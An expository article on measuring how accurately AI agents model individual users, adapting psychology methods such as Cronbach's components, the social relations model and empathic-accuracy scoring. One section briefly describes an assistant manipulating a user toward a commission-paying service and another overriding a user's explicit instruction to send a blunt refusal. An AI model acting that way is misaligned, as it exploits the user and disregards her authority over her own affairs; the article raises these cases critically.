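# Measuring whether an AI agent builds accurate models of the minds it interacts with

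## What counts as an accurate model of another mind?

Measuring how well an AI agent models the people it works with means checking its guesses about a person against what that person does, needs and worries about. Researchers have no answer key for this, a problem psychologists have also faced since the 1930s in studying whether people judge one another correctly.

Suppose an assistant has worked with a project manager for three months, reading her email, keeping her calendar and drafting some of her messages. A client now proposes adding a feature to a product and delaying the launch by two weeks to make room for it. The assistant could try to predict her answer. She might refuse, or agree and ask for more money. It could also try to infer what help she needs, perhaps a revised schedule or someone else to have the awkward conversation with the client. It could even try to infer a worry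 she has told nobody at work. Suppose her best engineer is close to resigning, and she fears that two more weeks of this project would make the engineer quit.

### Theory of mind and user models

In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use them to predict behaviour. The classic measure of it is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the best-known version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While Sally is away, a second doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look. To answer "in the basket", the child has to work from Sally's belief instead of the marble's actual location, and most children manage this from about the age of four. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could give the right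 answer just by knowing where the marble was.

Passing the test shows a general ability, because Sally has no history or character and anyone who had left the room would look in the basket. The assistant needs that ability and also knowledge of this particular manager.

A *user model* is anything in an agent's memory or internal activity that represents one particular user. (*Partner* is the broader term for any person or other agent whose mind is in question.) Some user models are plain text. *MAPLE* (2026), a design that splits an agent's memory, learning and personalisation into separate components, includes one with entries such as a preference for code over prose. The system looks up the entries relevant to the current question and adds them to the language model's prompt. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that reviews past conversations and writes up what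 the system has learned about the user. Other user models may exist only as patterns of activity inside the network while it processes the user's messages.

This definition sets no standard of quality. A file that correctly records the manager's diet, home town and dislike of long emails counts as a user model, even though it would barely help predict what she will tell the client.

The quality of a user model depends partly on what the agent uses it for. *Predicting* the manager means stating in advance what she will do, such as turn the client down. *Explaining* her means giving the beliefs and wants behind the refusal, such as her belief that a client who gets one late change will ask for another. *Adapting* to her means that the assistant changes its conduct to suit her, for example by drafting a refusal that offers the feature in the next release.

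An agent can manage one of these without the others. The assistant might predict the refusal because she has refused nine of the client's last ten requests, without knowing why she refuses. That works until circumstances change. If the client signs a contract that rules out further changes, her reason for refusing disappears, but the record of past refusals would still lead the assistant to predict a refusal. An explanation is valuable because it supports predictions in new situations. Those predictions need to be checked, because language models easily produce plausible explanations whether or not they are accurate.

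An agent can also store correct facts about a user and still adapt only superficially. *MAPLE* distinguishes surface personalisation, such as greeting a user by name, from behavioural personalisation, where the assistant learns to open with code for one user and with a business analogy for another. Researchers similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting a partner correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting well towards that particular partner).

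### Responses, needs and concerns

If the assistant records on Tuesday how it expects the manager to answer the client, and she answers on Wednesday, anyone with access to both the forecast and the answer can compare them. But an assistant that drafts her replies can make its own forecast come true, because a busy person will often send the draft she is given. A fair test therefore needs a reply that the assistant did not influence.

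Her needs are harder to verify. Saying that she needs help with the schedule means that she would do better, by her own goals, with that help than without it, and nobody can observe both versions of her week. Anyone scoring the assistant's guess must therefore use a proxy. Her requests are the obvious one, but people ask for the wrong thing, or don't ask because they don't know the help exists. Other proxies are her verdict afterwards, an experienced colleague's judgment, and the project's outcome, though the outcome also depends on the client, the engineer and luck.

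Existing products already show the gap between modelling a person's responses and modelling their needs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a workshop report, describes current systems as effective at modelling recent behaviour but poor at keeping a long-term profile that captures a person's more nuanced goals, such as learning a skill or managing a chronic illness. Such an agent might predict the manager's next email quite well but miss that she is trying to hand more decisions to her team over the course of a year.

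A person may have good reason to hide their concerns. The usual stand-in for knowing them directly is the person's own report, preferably made privately to a researcher and inaccessible to the assistant. Human judges also find such states hard to assess. In *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, the psychologist David Funder reports that acquaintances agree much more about whether someone is talkative than about whether that person tends to worry. In one study he cites, judges reached some accuracy on extraversion after watching a person for five seconds, but needed at least several minutes for neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Funder recommends asking people directly about their worries.

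Those judges were watching faces and listening to voices. An assistant has other evidence, such as messages sent at two in the morning or four visits in a week to the same engineer's calendar, so the order of difficulty may not be exactly the same. Scoring its guesses poses the same problem, though, because if the manager denies being worried about the engineer, the assistant may have guessed wrong, or she may be worried but not ready to admit it.

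### Funder's criteria

Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, set out what it would take to check a judgment about a real person, and distinguished errors from mistakes. An error is a departure from the answer that a laboratory model prescribes for an artificial stimulus. A mistake is a wrong judgment about the real world, such as misreading an actual person. Funder objected that psychologists had catalogued errors for years and concluded that people are bad at judging each other, even though the habits that produce errors in the laboratory may work well outside it. Similarly, the mechanisms that produce visual illusions on a printed page let us judge distance correctly in a street. Some studies had trained raters to avoid standard errors and then checked their ratings against outside facts. The training either did not help or made the ratings worse.

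Funder's distinction between errors and mistakes also applies to AI agents. A false-belief story has a correct answer because the experimenter built it in, so a wrong answer is an error in Funder's sense. Misreading the manager would be a mistake, and only facts about the manager can show whether the assistant has made one. Funder looked for such facts in people's behaviour and in agreement, either with the person's own view or among judges.

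Agreement with the person's own view is the easiest criterion to collect data for. Funder found that when the judges know the person well and the rating scales are reliable, their ratings correlate with the person's self-ratings at roughly 0.30 to 0.60. This criterion assumes that people know themselves well. It also rewards repetition, since two people who have discussed what one of them is like will agree for that reason alone. Suppose the manager tells the assistant in its first week that she is relaxed about deadlines, and the assistant stores the sentence. Three months later its description of her matches her own, although everyone who has seen her in the last days before a launch knows she is not relaxed about deadlines.

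One person's judgment of someone can also be compared with other people's judgments of them. Funder used two samples of Stanford undergraduates, one of 37 and one of 69, in which two peers described each student on 100 personality items. The pairs agreed beyond chance on more than half the items in each sample, and on 30 items in both. Disagreement is more informative than agreement here because it shows that at least one judge is wrong, while judges who agree may have made the same mistake.

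Judges do seem to agree about a person partly because they share stereotypes. In an experiment by Melinda Blackman and Funder, described in the W. W. Norton chapter, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation and then described one of the speakers. With longer viewing, agreement among the judges hardly changed, from 0.24 to 0.26, while agreement with the speaker's own self-description rose from 0.21 to 0.27. Funder thinks the judges began with the same stereotypes, and so agreed from the start whether or not the stereotypes fitted. The gain is small, and it depends on self-description as the measure of truth. Still, the same problem could arise when checking one language model's picture of a user by asking three others, because models that learned from much the same text may share much the same stereotypes.

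Funder thought prediction of behaviour was perhaps the most relevant criterion of all. In one study he cites, researchers timed how long three- and four-year-olds would wait for a snack they preferred, and compared the times with the parents' descriptions of their children. In another, researchers needed 1,440 direct measurements of behaviour over eight weeks to approach the reliability and validity of the average judgment of three people who knew the subject. People evidently learn a good deal about what others will do through ordinary acquaintance.

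Still, behaviour can test a model only on the mental states that affect behaviour. If the manager hides her worry about the engineer completely, she acts just as she would without it, so an assistant could forecast every reply she sends without knowing she is worried. A correct forecast also doesn't show how the assistant reached it, as with the assistant that counted refusals.

Funder's remedy is to look for convergence among different kinds of evidence. If the assistant's description of the manager matches what she and her colleagues say and how she later behaves, it is more likely to be right, though still not certain.

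### Understanding one person, or suiting everyone

Suppose the assistant meets all these criteria. It described the manager as conscientious, fair and a little wary of surprises, and she and two colleagues accepted the description. It also correctly predicted that she would ask what the delay would cost before answering the client.

None of this required any knowledge of her. Most project managers are conscientious, most would like to be thought fair, and probably all would ask about the cost. The assistant's conduct is ambiguous in the same way. It is polite and competent, keeps its messages short, and checks before sending anything important. That would suit almost any manager, and one treated this way for three months may well feel understood. The central difficulty in this subject is that behaviour that suits nearly everyone can be mistaken for understanding of one person.

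The same effect lets human judges score well by describing everyone favourably. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, people who habitually do this tend to be more accurate, because most people are honest, friendly and helpful.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot carried forward summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile drawn from a long intake survey, and a third's retained nothing between sessions. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation had some effect on how people shared information and took advice, and the study lasted only five days. Still, the result makes a user's sense of closeness poor evidence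 that the system knows that user.

An assistant shows knowledge of a particular manager only if it predicts her responses better than a generic baseline, a predictor that gives the same answer for every partner. An assistant that may answer a client on her behalf causes harm when she differs from the usual manager, for example if she would happily accept the delay because it gives her engineer a rest. A 2015 study by the psychologist Tera Letzring, described in the same textbook chapter, offers some support for the view that knowledge of people in general is enough. People with a good grasp of what most others are like had more social support and were more satisfied with life, while skill at seeing how individuals differ brought no clear benefit. But that study concerned people and their own social lives, not assistants acting for someone else.

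### Why accuracy matters, and to whom

Personal agents with lasting memory reached a mass audience in autumn 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced an agent that makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details a person mentioned only once. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported that it had more than 10 million users within weeks. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, dots, on 29 September (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026) and extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026).

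An assistant can use an accurate model of a person to help her or to exploit her. If it has correctly guessed that the manager fears losing her engineer, it could suggest lightening the engineer's workload. It could also steer her towards an expensive recruitment service that pays the assistant's maker a commission. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that repeated conversations can let an AI combine details that a user disclosed separately, and treats manipulation as using a person's concerns to narrow her choices towards a concealed objective. Persuading her with good reasons isn't manipulation. The commercial motive is plausible, since Engadget reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse and that Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions it handles. Meta says that Muse does not share people's conversations with its advertising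 systems.

An agent with no hidden objective can still do harm by trusting its model of a person over what the person says. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases where an assistant lets its understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without permission. For example, suppose a manager has softened every refusal she has sent for three months. Today she asks for a blunt one, but the assistant softens it anyway because that fits what it has learned about her.

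## How is knowing one person told apart from knowing people in general?

By the early 1950s psychologists had a standard way of testing how well one person understood another. Both people filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and then one filled it in again, answering as they thought the other had. The closer the guesses came to the other person's real answers, the higher the score for "empathy" or "social sensitivity". In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report that he turned into a journal article in 1955, the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that such scores mix several things, some of which require no knowledge of the other person.

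Three imaginary colleagues, Ana, Ben and Cy, each rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to move a deadline, take a phone call instead of an email, and work on a Saturday.

| | Move a deadline | Take a call | Work on Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Cy | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Average answer | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Ana's deviation from the average | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben's deviation | 0 | +1 | −2 |
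| Cy's deviation | −2 | 0 | +2 |

A generic baseline predicts 6, 8 and 3 for everybody. Its predictions are off by 1.11 points on average and have a correlation of 0.82 with the nine real answers. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For Ben alone, the correlation across the three questions is above 0.99, even though the baseline contains no information specific to him. It does well because all three people would rather take a phone call than work on a Saturday.

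A predictor that is always exactly 2 points too low gives Ana 6, 5 and 1. (Ben's last prediction is −1, which is off the scale but doesn't affect the arithmetic.) This predictor's average error is 2, nearly twice the baseline's, although it gets every difference between the three colleagues right. Anyone choosing between the two by average error would pick the baseline, which has no knowledge of individuals.

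### Cronbach's components

Cronbach measured error by squaring the gap between each prediction and the real answer, because squared errors can be split into parts that add up to the total. He found four parts, and all of them measure error, so lower numbers are better, even for the two with "accuracy" in their names. The table gives the squared error per person, summed over the three questions, for both predictors.

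| Component | What the judge gets wrong | Generic baseline | Always 2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The general level of everyone's answers | 0 | 12 |
| Differential elevation | Which people give higher answers overall | 0.22 | 0 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which questions get higher answers from people in general | 0 | 0 |
| Differential accuracy | How a particular person answers a particular question, once the other three are removed | 5.78 | 0 |
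| Total | | 6 | 12 |

The baseline is wrong only about individuals, whereas the other predictor's error is entirely in the general level. The psychologist David Kenny (2021) says most analysts treat differential elevation and differential accuracy as real accuracy and the other two components as artefacts, though he thinks those two can be meaningful in some situations. Stereotype accuracy is now usually called *normative accuracy*.

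The mixture had already misled people. Kamla Chowdhry and Theodore Newcomb had asked members of several groups to estimate what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. Leaders estimated more accurately than other members, which looked like evidence that leaders understand their groups. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders might only have been using the right part of the percentage scale more often.

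Cronbach also analyzed a small data set from Cornell University, in which eight candidates for interviewing jobs interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers to a questionnaire. Some judges had consistently better differential accuracy than others from one question to the next (a reliability of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect consistency). How far apart each judge spread their predictions was also consistent (0.79), and judges who assumed large differences between people kept making large errors. But the judges' ability to predict who would score higher than whom was barely consistent (0.18). The data show how a habit of answering can be mistaken for insight into other people, though with eight people and eight questions they are only an illustration, as Cronbach said.

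The spread of predictions matters because real knowledge of individuals can make predictions worse. For a single question, once the average is right, the mean squared error is

s² + t² − 2rst

where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the predictions across people, t is the spread of the true answers, and r is the correlation between the two. The error is smallest when s equals r times t. A judge whose guesses correlate only weakly with the truth should therefore make them nearly the same for everyone.

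Cronbach's example was a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose the teacher's estimates correlate 0.4 with the true scores. If the teacher instead guesses the average for every pupil, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 16 points. If the teacher's estimates are spread as widely as the real scores, the typical error rises to 17.5. Reducing their standard deviation to 6.4, which is 0.4 times 16, lowers the error to 14.7, because the teacher is making better use of the same knowledge. Cronbach concluded that teachers who know little about their pupils' individual patterns should probably teach them all by a method designed for the typical pupil. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that has picked up a few hints about its user. Testing whether it has learned anything about her requires a different measure from testing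 whether it has learned enough to treat her differently.

Kenny writes that Cronbach's critique in effect stopped research on accuracy for a generation. Psychologists concluded that accuracy was too complicated to measure, or that it didn't exist. Later methods kept Cronbach's components but estimated them better.

### How someone behaves, and how she behaves with you

Cronbach's analysis takes one judge at a time. The social relations model takes a whole group of people who judge one another. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, presents it as a sum:

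impression = group average + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect

Suppose people in an office rate one another's patience from 0 to 10, with an average of 6. Dev gives everyone about a point more than other raters do, so his perceiver effect is +1. The project manager gets half a point less than the average person, so her target effect is −0.5. From these figures one would expect Dev to give her 6.5. He gives her 8, and the remaining 1.5 is the relationship effect, the part of his impression that is peculiar to him and her. (Some of it may be random error, which only repeated ratings can remove.)

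Telling knowledge of one person apart from knowledge of people in general requires several raters who each judge several people, usually in a round-robin design, where everyone judges everyone else. With only one assistant and one user, there are no other ratings to compare with, so a rating of 8 for patience could come from a generous rater, a patient manager or something specific to that pair.

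Behaviour can be split in the same way. The manager may be impatient with most people but patient with Dev. In 1987 Kenny and Linda Albright used this split to distinguish two kinds of accuracy. *Generalized accuracy* is how well others' general view of a person matches how that person generally behaves. *Dyadic accuracy* is how well one particular judge's view of a person matches how that person behaves with that judge. Despite its name, generalized accuracy is knowledge of an individual, because it concerns how the manager differs from other people.

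One might expect people to be best at dyadic accuracy. The psychologist William Swann argued in 1984 that we should be especially good at predicting how others will behave towards us. Kenny lists three studies that tested this against observed behaviour:

- Among people who had only just met, generalized accuracy for extraversion was 0.56.
- Among fraternity members playing a competitive game, it was 0.43 for competitiveness and 0.63 for extraversion.
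- Among ten-year-old boys at play, it was 0.56 for aggressiveness.

None of the three found any dyadic accuracy. This surprised Kenny, who points to indirect evidence for it elsewhere, but the results are a reason not to take it for granted. They also indicate how accurate a single human judge is. Kenny puts the correlation between one person's judgment and the truth at about 0.32, which he equates to being right roughly 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

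Different AI systems would face different halves of this problem. An assistant that reads the manager's email sees how she treats clients, staff and her boss, while a chatbot she talks to in the evening sees only how she treats a chatbot. If she is blunt with software but careful with people, the chatbot could predict her next message to it very well and still be quite wrong about what she will write to her engineer. A test should therefore state who or what the person is dealing with when the predicted behaviour occurs.

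### Normative and distinctive accuracy as two slopes

Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model, from 2010, combines Cronbach's components with the social relations model. It is a regression, a formula that predicts one quantity from others by giving each a weight. Here it predicts a judge's rating of a person on many traits:

rating = b₀ + b_D × (truth − average truth) + b_N × average truth + error

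"Truth" is the best available measure of the person on that trait, such as a self-description combined with descriptions by close friends. "Average truth" is the mean of that measure over everyone in the sample. The weight b_N, called normative accuracy, is how closely the ratings follow the average person's profile. The weight b_D, called distinctive accuracy, is how closely they follow the ways this person differs from that average. Both weights can vary by judge and by target, so researchers can ask whether some people are better judges and whether some are easier to judge.

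In the three-person example, the generic baseline has a normative slope of 1 and a distinctive slope of 0. The predictor that is always 2 too low has a slope of 1 on both, and its constant error appears in b₀, which is −2. A predictor that got the direction of every deviation right but made each one half its true size would have a distinctive slope of 0.5.

Kenny (2021), summarizing research on good judges, describes a slightly different version of the model, which uses the truth itself and the average truth as predictors. The distinctive slope is the same in both versions, but the normative slope is smaller in Kenny's by the size of the distinctive slope, so two published normative slopes may not be comparable.

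Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022) explain in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* why the normative slope is hard to interpret. Paige might correctly see that Tyler is more outgoing than careless because she paid attention to him, or because she knows that most people are. The average profile is also flattering, so judges who think well of everybody score higher on the normative slope. Distinctive accuracy is much harder to achieve by luck, and judges generally show less of it.

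In one study, 547 people met and rated one another. When participants found someone more attractive than others did, they also formed a more favourable impression of that person. If the group as a whole found the person less attractive, these participants also understood the person less accurately, so a more favourable impression can come with less accurate understanding.

In *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions*, Biesanz and Lauren Human (2010) showed that the two slopes can move in opposite directions when only the perceiver's goal changes. They randomly chose some perceivers to receive a single sentence telling them to form accurate impressions, and gave the others no particular goal. Those who received the instruction agreed more with what was distinctive in people's self-descriptions and less with the average profile. In particular, they saw people less positively.

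A test that scored only overall agreement would have combined the gain and the loss, and might have shown no change or even a decline. The same could happen with an AI assistant. As it learns how its manager differs from other managers, it may become somewhat less accurate about how she resembles them, and an overall score might not show what it has learned.

Among people, accuracy on one trait is also a weak predictor of accuracy on another. Kenny cites a review by Katja Schlegel, Thomas Boone and Judith Hall of ten studies, in which a good judge in one domain of personality was a good judge in another only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. AI systems may not share this pattern, but it is a good reason to test them on many kinds of question.

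### Judging others by oneself

A judge may also predict another person by asking what they themselves would do. Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, defines *assumed similarity* as a perceiver's belief that someone else is the same on some dimension as the perceiver sees him- or herself. Tessa West and Kenny's truth and bias model, published in 2011, gives a way to measure it. The model treats a judgment as the result of two pulls, one from the truth and one from some source of bias:

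judgment − average truth = directional bias + t × (truth − average truth) + b × bias variable + error

The directional bias is the overall tendency to judge too high or too low. The weight t, or truth force, measures how strongly the truth attracts the judgment, and b, or bias force, measures how strongly the bias variable attracts it. The bias variable can be anything the researcher suspects of influencing the judgment. If it is the judge's own answer to the same question, measured from its average, then b is called assumed similarity.

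Suppose a fourth colleague, whose own answers are 8, 7 and 3, predicts those answers for everyone. The predictions are perfect for Ana but wrong by 2 points on every question for Ben. The average error across all three people is 1.44, which is worse than the generic baseline. The truth force is 0 and the bias force is 1. But if Ana were the only person in the study, no statistical method could distinguish this colleague from someone who knew her thoroughly, because her answers and the colleague's are identical.

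A language model can make the same kind of prediction if it has default answers, which are the ones it gives when nobody has told it whom to imagine. A user whose preferences happen to match those defaults would find the model perceptive. A researcher can estimate b by recording the model's default answers alongside its predictions, provided that the study includes users whose answers differ from those defaults.

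Cronbach had warned against a cruder approach, in which researchers correlated scores for accuracy with scores for "projection" and drew psychological conclusions. The two scores share some components, so they would be correlated even if everyone had answered at random. Projection, or guessing from one's own case, may still be a good strategy for someone who knows little about a person but has good reason to think they are alike. The resulting accuracy isn't evidence of having learned anything about that person.

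### Three controls

Comparing an agent's predictions with a **generic baseline** rules out accuracy that comes only from knowing people in general. For ratings, the usual baseline is the average human answer to each question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) calculates this average from the other participants only, so that nobody's own answer helps to predict them. In a group of three, leaving out each person's own answer raises the baseline's average error from 1.11 to 1.67, but in a sample of thousands it makes almost no difference.

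Researchers often leave out the comparison with the average answer. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models to stand in for human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

The baseline is also used in *de-meaned R²*, which measures what is left when general knowledge is removed. Each question's average human answer is subtracted from both the real answers and the predictions. De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations across all people and questions, and it runs from 0 to 1. The generic baseline predicts no deviations, so there is nothing to correlate and it earns no credit. The predictor that is always 2 too low scores 1.

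The predictor got that perfect score even though every prediction was wrong. De-meaned R² stays the same if all the predictions are off by the same amount, or if all the predicted deviations are too large or too small by the same factor. It does fall if the predictor misjudges the average by different amounts on different questions. If a predictor got all the deviations right but placed everyone 2 points too high on deadlines and 2 points too low on phone calls, its de-meaned R² would drop to 0.43. Subtracting the predictor's own averages instead of the human ones would prevent that drop. Researchers should report ordinary error alongside de-meaned R², because an assistant that is about to answer a client on the manager's behalf needs to get the answer itself right.

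Beating the baseline does not quite prove that the agent knows individuals. The baseline may be poor, perhaps because it comes from a different population or an earlier year, and the agent may just have a better idea of what people in general are like. A swap test checks this by giving the agent another person's history or profile and scoring its predictions against the original person's answers. When the predictions depend only on the profile, swapping the finished predictions between people is equivalent. If the score barely changes, the agent's accuracy did not come from information about the particular person.

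In the example, pass the second predictor's numbers one person along, so that Ben gets Ana's predictions, Cy gets Ben's and Ana gets Cy's.

| Predictor | Average error | Correlation with the nine answers | Correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic baseline | 1.11 | 0.82 | none |
| Always 2 too low | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always 2 too low, passed one person along | 2.00 | 0.52 | −0.50 |

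The average error stays the same because the constant error of 2 happens to cancel some of the new errors and add to others. The ordinary correlation falls but stays fairly high, because the swapped predictions are still higher for phone calls than for Saturdays. The correlation of deviations falls from 1 to −0.5, so it is the most useful measure here. It should be checked before it is squared, since squaring would turn −0.5 into 0.25, which looks decent.

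The negative value comes from the small group. Deviations on each question add up to zero, so if Ana is above the average, the others must together be below it. For a perfect predictor, giving each person someone else's predictions at random produces an average correlation of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of people. That is −0.5 for three people and nearly zero for a thousand. In one dataset of 1,728 participants, Ahn and colleagues reassigned a language model's predictions 10,000 times, and its de-meaned R² fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent, so the original predictions did contain a small amount of real information about individuals.

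A predictor's score should be compared with a test-retest ceiling, because people do not give the same answers every time and a predictor should not be penalized for failing to foresee a passing mood. Suppose each person's deviation on a question consists of a stable part and random noise, and the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on another. If the same people answer the same questions twice, the correlation between their deviations on the two occasions equals the stable part's share of the variance. On these assumptions, that share is also the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could reach, and a predictor would reach it by getting the stable part exactly right.

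Ahn and colleagues estimated this ceiling at 61.2 percent, using 2,058 people who answered a set of questions twice, about four weeks apart. A de-meaned R² of 30 percent on those questions would therefore be about half of what was possible.

The ceiling is higher than the score people get by predicting themselves, because a person's earlier answer contains noise too. It would explain only about 37 percent of the variance in the later answer, the square of 0.612. An agent that had worked out the stable part of the person's answers from a lot of evidence could in principle predict the later answer better than the earlier one does.

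Of the 61.2 percentage points that were stable, 54.8 came from how particular people answered particular questions, which is what Cronbach's differential accuracy measures. Only 6.4 came from a general tendency to answer high or low, so knowing that the manager is generally agreeable would cover little of what can be known about her answers.

A score above the ceiling would be suspicious, because the agent might have seen the answers in advance or influenced them, as an assistant does when it drafts its user's replies. But the ceiling might also be too low. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) points out that people sometimes change their opinions between two surveys, so the correlation between their answers understates how reliable each answer was. Its retest benchmarks include one with a gap of ten days and another with a gap of two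 years. If the manager's answers change because her engineer resigned between the two surveys, the change will count as noise in the retest, but an assistant that read the resignation letter might predict the new answers correctly. For an agent that follows someone's life, the ceiling should come from answers given a short time apart.

### Why group stereotypes are a harder baseline

Subtracting the overall average removes only what is true of everybody. Suppose Ana and Ben are engineers, Cy works in sales, and a predictor is given only their jobs. It predicts the typical engineer's answers, 7, 8 and 2, for both Ana and Ben, and the typical salesperson's, 4, 8 and 5, for Cy. Its average error is 0.67, well below the generic baseline's 1.11. Its deviations correlate 0.82 with the real ones, for a de-meaned R² of 0.67. Cy is the only salesperson and so matches the type exactly, which inflates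 these scores. Still, the predictor does this well with no information that distinguishes Ana from Ben.

This predictor would even pass a careless swap test. Giving each person's predictions to the next person lowers the correlation of deviations from 0.82 to −0.41, because an engineer gets a salesperson's answers and vice versa. But Ana's and Ben's predictions are identical, so swapping only those two leaves the score unchanged. For a predictor with real knowledge of both, the same swap would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33. A swap test should therefore swap predictions between people who look alike on paper.

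Stereotypes can also be more accurate than individual judgments. Cronbach cites research by N. L. Gage in which judges predicted strangers more accurately by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual. This fits the IQ example, where guesses about individual differences make predictions worse unless the judge has good evidence for them.

Language models can easily rely on group knowledge, since a user's job, age and home town often appear in the first few messages. In the dataset Ahn and colleagues used for their swap test, a model given only demographic details reached about half the de-meaned R² it reached with a full record of each participant's earlier surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a related shortcut in a question about disliking change, where most models based their answers largely on how personally relevant the respondent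 had said the changes were.

Knowing one person is hard to separate from knowing a group because groups can be narrowed without limit. "Engineers" can become "engineers over forty", then "engineers over forty who manage a team and have turned down nine of a client's last ten requests". At some point only one person fits the description, and the stereotype has become knowledge of that person. No statistic can identify that point. Researchers can decide beforehand which facts a stranger could have learned from a staff directory or a short introduction, give all of those facts to the baseline, and credit the agent only with what it predicts beyond the baseline.

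## How can needs and concerns be scored when only behaviour is visible?

Generic baselines and swap tests require a true answer to compare each prediction with, which is easy to get for a questionnaire response but not for a worry or a need. Psychologists have mostly asked people what was on their minds and treated the reply as the truth.

### Guessing thoughts moment by moment

In the late 1980s the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues began to study *empathic accuracy*, meaning how well one person infers the specific content of another's passing thoughts and feelings. Their original procedure works like this:

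1. An experimenter shows two people into a waiting room and leaves on a pretext. A hidden camera films them for six minutes. The experimenter then tells them about the recording and asks permission to use it.
2. Each person watches the tape alone and stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling. They write down the time and what it was.
3. Each person watches again, and this time the experimenter pauses the tape at the moments the partner marked. The viewer writes down what the partner was thinking or feeling.
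4. Five to eight raters compare each guess with the partner's own note. They give 0 for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content.
5. The researchers turn each viewer's points into a percentage of the maximum.

A common variant shows the same tape of strangers to many viewers, so that everyone faces the same task. *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007) used it with 197 students, who averaged 6.87 points out of 32, about 21 percent. One speaker on the tape had reported being bored. Viewers scored 0 for guessing that the speaker was interested, 1 for guessing calm and unemotional, and 2 for guessing uninterested, bored and uncomfortable.

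That last guess got full marks even though the speaker had not mentioned discomfort. Language models readily write long answers that cover several possibilities, so anyone scoring a model this way should limit the length of its guesses or deduct points for wrong additions.

Some guesses match the partner's thoughts by chance. To estimate how many, researchers randomly pair guesses with thoughts the partner reported at other moments, and raters score these mismatched pairs in the usual way. In Ickes's early studies, the mismatched pairs scored about 5 percent.

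### Friends and strangers

In 1992 Linda Stinson and Ickes compared pairs of male friends with pairs of male strangers and found that the friends read each other more accurately. In studies of this kind, including theirs, strangers score about 20 percent and close friends about 30, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Even married couples rarely score above 35 percent, a ceiling that the psychologist Nicholas Epley also quotes from Ickes in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*.

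Stinson and Ickes found that the friends' advantage came mainly from inferring each other's thoughts about events in another place or time, where what they already knew about each other helped. The friends also interacted more, which could have given them more to go on, and they were more alike in sociability, which could have helped them get on better. Neither difference accounted for their higher scores.

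An assistant with a long memory might have the same kind of advantage. While the manager approves a slide, anyone could guess that she is thinking about it. If she is actually thinking about her engineer's job interview, only someone who knows about the engineer has much chance of guessing that. A test of how well an assistant knows someone should therefore score thoughts about what the person is doing separately from thoughts about other things.

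The 5 percent allowance for luck can also be far too small. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis, Hodges and colleagues showed 161 students interviews with women who had recently had their first child. Each student saw about 12 women and guessed four thoughts per woman. Raters then scored some of the guesses against the wrong thoughts.

| What the raters compared the guess with | Average score out of 100 |
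|---|---|
| The woman's thought at that moment | 24.2 |
| Another thought of the same woman | 20.3 |
| A thought of a different woman | 16.5 |

The students could have earned about two thirds of their score with only a general idea of what new mothers think about. The gap between the two mismatched scores could have been due to chance, so there was little evidence that the students had learned anything specific to each woman. Guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were also more accurate, especially when the woman's actual thought fitted it too.

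Mismatched guesses probably did so much better than 5 percent because all the women were talking about the same experience. Project managers discussing a late launch would also have a lot in common, so an assistant's score needs the same swap test, which compares each guess with a different person's thoughts. The test would also expose vague guesses, because a guess that fits almost any moment scores nearly as well against the wrong one.

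Lewis and colleagues also found that accuracy depended more on which thought was being guessed than on who was guessing. Differences between thoughts accounted for 19 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between the students guessing accounted for about 7 percent. A comparison of two assistants should therefore test both on the same large set of moments.

### What the method assumes about self-report

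The procedure treats people's notes about their own thoughts as correct. The notes are correct only if people noticed the thought, remember it accurately a few minutes later, can put it into words and are willing to share it.

Memory is a particular worry because the replay can prompt new thoughts. Hall and Schmid Mast told their speakers to report only what they distinctly remembered experiencing during the conversation, not anything that first occurred to them while watching. Nobody can check whether they succeeded. Willingness to report is even harder to secure at work, where the manager may leave her engineer out of the notes if she suspects her employer will see them.

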